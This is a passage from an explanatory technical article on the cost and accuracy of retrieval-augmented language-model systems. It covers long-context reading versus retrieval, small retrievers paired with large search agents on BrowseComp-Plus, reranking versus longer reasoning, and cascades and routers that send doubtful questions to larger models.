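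Cost becomes a problem well before the documents fill the context window. LightOn's *RAG to Riches* describes a typical case with 1,000 pages, or about 600,000 tokens, and 1,000 questions a day. LightOn sells retrieval software, but the costs are easy to calculate independently. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, reading all 600,000 tokens costs $2.40 per question, or $0.12 if they are already cached. Reading five retrieved passages, about 5,800 tokens in total, costs $0.02. The daily cost is $2,400 without caching, about $120 if the cache never expires, and $23 with retrieval. A team with 20 questions a day might pay to read everything because the system is simpler, but its questions would mostly arrive too far apart to benefit from a five-minute cache.

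Giving a model more text doesn't necessarily produce better answers. In tests by Ak and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the ten most relevant pages of a long PDF than with the whole document, though newer models may handle long inputs better.

Reading whole documents is more practical once a search has narrowed the archive to one or two. A 50,000-token contract costs half a cent to read with Claude Haiku 5.5, and the model's input then includes both Harlow's name on page one and clause 14 on page nine. The search only has to find the right contract, which is easier than finding the right clause.

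## How well do small retrievers and large models work together?

A company can use both small and large models in one lookup. A large model can run the search loop and call a small retriever, or a small search agent can collect documents for a large model to read. In a cascade, a small model answers every question, and software sends only the questions with doubtful answers to a large model.

### A small retriever under a large agent

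Reason-ModernColBERT is a late-interaction retriever with 149 million parameters, trained for questions that require reasoning. LightOn's *The Bloated Retriever Era Is Over* (2026) reports that in March, a search agent using it answered 87.59% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, 7.59 percentage points more than the previous best system. Some of the systems it beat use retrievers 54 times as large.

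The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5, which planned the searches, read the results and wrote the answers. Other runs pair GPT-5 or the open model gpt-oss-120b with different retrievers, so readers can separate the model's contribution from the retriever's. The table's results come from LightOn's *Agent-ModernColBERT* page, except those for the two models without a retriever, which come from Chen and colleagues.

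| Retriever | Agent can open whole documents | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| BM25 | no | 29.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (8 billion) | no | 44.1% | 71.7% |
| Reason-ModernColBERT (149 million) | no | 59.0% | 79.5% |
| Reason-ModernColBERT (149 million) | yes | 61.2% | 87.6% |

With GPT-5, replacing the 8-billion-parameter embedding model with Reason-ModernColBERT adds 7.8 points. Giving the agent a tool to open whole documents adds another 8.1, about half of the total improvement over the older GPT-5 run. The choice of agent matters more than either change, since GPT-5 scores 20 to 28 points higher than gpt-oss-120b with the same retriever and tools. Part of that lead may come from memory. GPT-5 answers a quarter of the questions without searching, and Chen and colleagues suspect that its training data included the questions.

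The extra tool also explains most of the drop in searches. GPT-5 made 21.7 searches per question with the 8-billion-parameter model, 19.3 with Reason-ModernColBERT, and 13.3 once it could also open documents. Without the tool, it gets only the first 512 tokens of each result. Those tokens include the answer for 86.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions, but they would not include clause 14 of the Harlow contract. Weaker models may not use such a tool well. When Chen and colleagues gave it to Qwen3-32B, the model opened about one document for every four questions, and its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

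Differences of two or three points on this benchmark mean little, because what appears to be the same GPT-5 run with Qwen3 Embedding scored 70.1%, 71.7% and 73.0% in three publications that used different judges. Reason-ModernColBERT's lead is larger than that, but it may not hold on other collections. *SAGE* (2026), which tested retrieval on longer documents, found that BM25 consistently beat embedding models built from language models.

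A good small retriever helps most when the agent is weaker. One such retriever lifted gpt-oss-120b to 59.0%, slightly above GPT-5 with BM25. Stronger agents can partly compensate for poor retrieval. Nvidia's agent narrowed the gap between two embedding models by 57%. Hsu and colleagues describe one way to compensate. When GPT-5.5 found no support for a candidate answer, it tended to return to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for the same wrong candidate.

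The newest frontier models may not need a trained retriever for these questions. In *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol answered 193 of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly (96.5%) by searching the files with ordinary terminal commands, at a cost of 11 cents per question. A small retriever still makes cheaper agents more accurate and can rank collections too large for file search. But for the Harlow archive, it would need about 100 gigabytes of storage before compression, with 128 two-byte numbers for each of the 400 million tokens.

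### Searching with the agent's reasoning

Before an agent searches, it usually writes out its reasoning about what it has learned and what is missing. Most systems then send only a short query to the retriever. Agent-ModernColBERT, which also has 149 million parameters, receives both the query and the reasoning. After reading clause 14, for example, an agent might search for "Harlow framework agreement" and add that it needs the notice period from an agreement signed before the contract. Late interaction suits these long queries because it can match each part of the reasoning to a different part of a document.

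Training the model on 5,238 examples from an agent's searches took LightOn about five minutes, according to *Deep Research is now Open* (2026). With gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 63.9% without the tool for opening documents and 72.5% with it. LightOn notes that 72.5% is higher than GPT-5's score with the 8-billion-parameter embedding model, but that GPT-5 didn't have the tool in that run.

The fairest comparison for Agent-ModernColBERT is with AgentIR-4B, a single-vector model 26 times as large and trained on the same data. Without the tool, AgentIR-4B scored 67.0%, three points more than the smaller model. LightOn left out AgentIR-4B's results with the tool because it couldn't reproduce the original AgentIR results exactly. Agent-ModernColBERT comes close to the larger model, but these results don't show that it is better.

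### When reranking saves tokens

An agent can also get better results by reranking each search, or by reasoning longer between searches. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, in *Rerank Before You Reason*, compared the two using a measure they call Effective Token Cost:

ETC = fresh input + α × cached input + β × output

The weights α and β reflect the lower price of cached input and the higher price of output, respectively. The tested values were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for α, and 3, 5 and 7 for β.

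The agents, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each attempted all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort. An 8-billion-parameter embedding model retrieved candidate documents, a reranker reordered the top 10, 20 or 50, and the agent received the best five. The reranker was either the agent's own model, writing out a ranking at low reasoning effort, or a 0.6-billion-parameter cross-encoder. The cross-encoder's token cost was multiplied by 0.32 because it needs less computation per token.

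These are results for gpt-oss-20b, with the costs worked out from the published token counts at α = 0.1 and β = 3:

| Reasoning effort | Reranking | Correct answers | ETC per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | none | 35.6% | 81,000 |
| Medium | 20 candidates, cross-encoder | 43.1% | 123,000 |
| Medium | 20 candidates, gpt-oss-20b | 43.4% | 232,000 |
| High | none | 41.4% | 290,000 |
| High | 50 candidates, cross-encoder | 52.9% | 540,000 |
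| High | 50 candidates, gpt-oss-20b | 56.0% | 1,627,000 |

At the same reasoning effort, reranking uses more tokens than it saves. At medium effort, the cross-encoder reduced the agent's own use by only about 2,000 tokens per question and added 44,000. Reranking saves tokens overall only if it lets a team lower the reasoning effort. Medium effort with the cross-encoder is about as accurate as high effort without reranking and uses 58% fewer tokens.

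The cross-encoder probably takes even less compute than this. The factor of 0.32 is for inputs of 32,768 tokens, but here each input is one query and one passage of at most 512 tokens. At that length, the same calculation gives a factor of about 0.1.

The measured saving is much larger for gpt-oss-120b, but mostly because of a caching problem. Medium effort with 20 reranked candidates used 179,000 effective tokens per question and answered 54.0% of questions correctly, compared with 1,264,000 tokens and 51.2% for high effort alone. In the high-effort run, the conversations outgrew the model's input limit, and less than 2% of the input came from the cache. If 95% had come from the cache, as it did with gpt-oss-20b, high effort would have used about 209,000 effective tokens, and the saving would have been about 15%.

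Reranking also saves time when it replaces high reasoning effort. With 32 questions running at once, gpt-oss-120b averaged 16 seconds per question at medium effort with 20 reranked candidates, and 185 seconds at high effort without reranking.

### A small searcher and a large reader

A small search agent such as Context-1 can return a list of documents for a larger model to answer from. The larger model doesn't have to be a frontier model if the list is complete. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the documents with evidence for each question, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.6% when it searched with BM25.

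In a more flexible version, the large model assigns searches to the small one. Gu and Lin's system pairs GPT-6.1 Sol with Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that fits on one workstation graphics card. For the Harlow question, a search task might be to find the notice clause in the contract. The small model searches, opens documents and returns a short report with quotations, and software checks that each quotation appears in the cited document. If the report mentions a framework agreement, GPT-6.1 Sol can assign a second search. Neither model needs extra training.

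GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 663 of 694 questions from several benchmarks, both with and without the small model's help. With help, its own cost fell from 9.1 cents per question to 3.7. The saving was smallest where GPT-6.1 Sol could search files directly, because terminal commands return only the matching lines, which left less reading to hand over to the small model.

These figures exclude the cost of the small model, which made an average of 194 calls per question. At $0.00028 per call, those calls would cancel out the saving of 5.4 cents. In the same study's coding tests, where the small model reasoned before acting, its calls cost at least $0.0009 each at a hosting company's prices. Search calls should be cheaper because the model didn't reason first, but a company that rents the small model by the token might save little or nothing. The arrangement makes more sense for a company that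 already owns a suitable graphics card with spare capacity.

The subagents can be small if each gets a narrow task. In *PARSER* (2026), a lead agent gives each subagent one short piece of a document and one specific question. Using subagents with 4 billion parameters instead of 2 billion improved the results, but going up to 9 billion didn't improve them further.

### Sending only doubtful questions to the large model

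In a cascade, the small model tries every question, and the large model handles a share p of them. The average cost and accuracy are:

cost = c_small + p × c_large

accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on kept questions + p × accuracy on escalated questions

Neon puts the cost of a search at $0.0003 for a small model and $0.03 for a frontier model. If the small model handles every question first and 20% are then sent to the frontier model, the average cost is $0.0003 + 0.2 × $0.03 = $0.0063 per question, about a fifth of the cost of using the frontier model alone.

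Accuracy depends on which 20% of questions the system sends to the large model, though the cost is the same for any 20%. If the small model gets 150 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the large model would correct 100 of those errors without adding new ones, the large model alone would be right 95% of the time.

| Which 200 questions the system escalates | Small model's errors among them | Correct answers overall |
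|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 30 | 87% |
| Chosen with a fairly good measure of doubt | 90 | 91% |
| Chosen with a perfect measure of doubt | 150 | 95% |

The cascade saves less when the large model is cheaper. If Claude Haiku 5.5 could do the search for $0.00075 per question, the cascade would cost $0.00045 and save $3 on 10,000 questions. Escalated questions take longer, because the user waits for both models.

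### Finding the doubtful answers

The retriever's top score is a poor guide because it only slightly separates successful searches from failed ones. The small model's uncertainty about its own words may work better. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) tests two measures of this uncertainty. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If "ninety" and "sixty" are the only options and equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and if "ninety" has a probability of 98%, it is 0.14 bits. Semantic entropy measures how much several answers to the same question differ in meaning. It requires five answers per question, which would raise the small model's cost in the example from $0.0003 to about $0.0015.

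The usefulness of a model's confidence depends on the model. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) built cascades for grading students' work, each using a small and a large model from the same vendor. The Claude cascade cost 76% less than the large model alone, with no clear loss of agreement with human graders. The Gemini cascade lost some agreement because the small model's confidence was a poor indicator of whether its grades were right.

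Neither a confidence score nor a fact-checking model can detect an amendment that the search missed, so a cascade for contracts also needs rules about the search itself, such as escalating any question about a contract with amendments.

### What cascades and routers have saved

Cascades work well when the small model handles most cases. *JevCascade* (Li and Chen, 2026) combined decision models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. On easy science questions, where the smallest model was right 95.9% of the time, the cascade matched the largest model for about 16% of its cost, assuming cost is proportional to size. On the harder MMLU exam questions, where the smallest model was right 41.5% of the time, matching the largest model took about 56% of its cost. Asking the same small model again with the options in a different order barely helped.

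*Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (Shankar, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) tested its method on eight document classification tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the small model and GPT-4o as the large one. The target was 90% agreement with GPT-4o, rather than 90% accuracy. The method cost 86% less than GPT-4o alone and 48.5% less than ordinary cascades, which implies that ordinary cascades cost roughly three quarters less than GPT-4o alone.

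The extra saving came from giving the small model easier questions and less text. To find court opinions that overturn a lower court's decision, the small model can first check whether a short excerpt mentions a lower court. If the excerpt clearly doesn't, the answer is no, and neither model has to read the whole opinion. A company extracting notice periods from all its contracts could similarly first rule out those with no termination clause.

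A router decides before anyone has answered. It avoids paying for a failed first attempt, but it has less to go on. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteDRAG*, tested the choice between a single retrieval and an agent that searches repeatedly, on two sets of questions about long documents:

| Who answers correctly | DocBench | MMLongBench-Doc |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 69.2% | 44.2% |
| Only the agent | 3.1% | 6.7% |
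| Only the single retrieval | 2.1% | 3.6% |

A perfect router would send at most 7% of these questions to the agent, but those few are evidently difficult to recognise. RouteDRAG's trained router, which uses the question and the first retrieved passages, sent 79.3%. Its agent was somewhat improved, and routing was more accurate than sending every question to that agent, but it reduced model calls by only about 15%.

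Routers can do better when they read more evidence. *RAGCompass* (2026) runs five retrievers and has a 0.6-billion-parameter model choose which set of passages to answer from. This raised accuracy by 7.7 points over the best single retriever and added 3.9% to the time per question. An 8-billion-parameter model not trained for the task gained only 0.2 points from the same evidence, and it picked the first set 52% of the time.

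A router's savings are hard to judge without knowing its accuracy. In *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG* (2026), a simple classifier identified the question type correctly 93% of the time, with a simulated token saving of 28%. Sending every question to the method that uses the fewest tokens would have saved 60%, regardless of how well that method answered the harder questions.

None of these tests covers a small search model backed by a late-2026 frontier model, so a team has to measure its own cascade. It can run both models on a few hundred real questions, sort the small model's answers by confidence, and find the lowest confidence threshold that gives acceptable accuracy. It should test the number of retrieved passages at the same time, because *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) found that the best number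 changes with the threshold.
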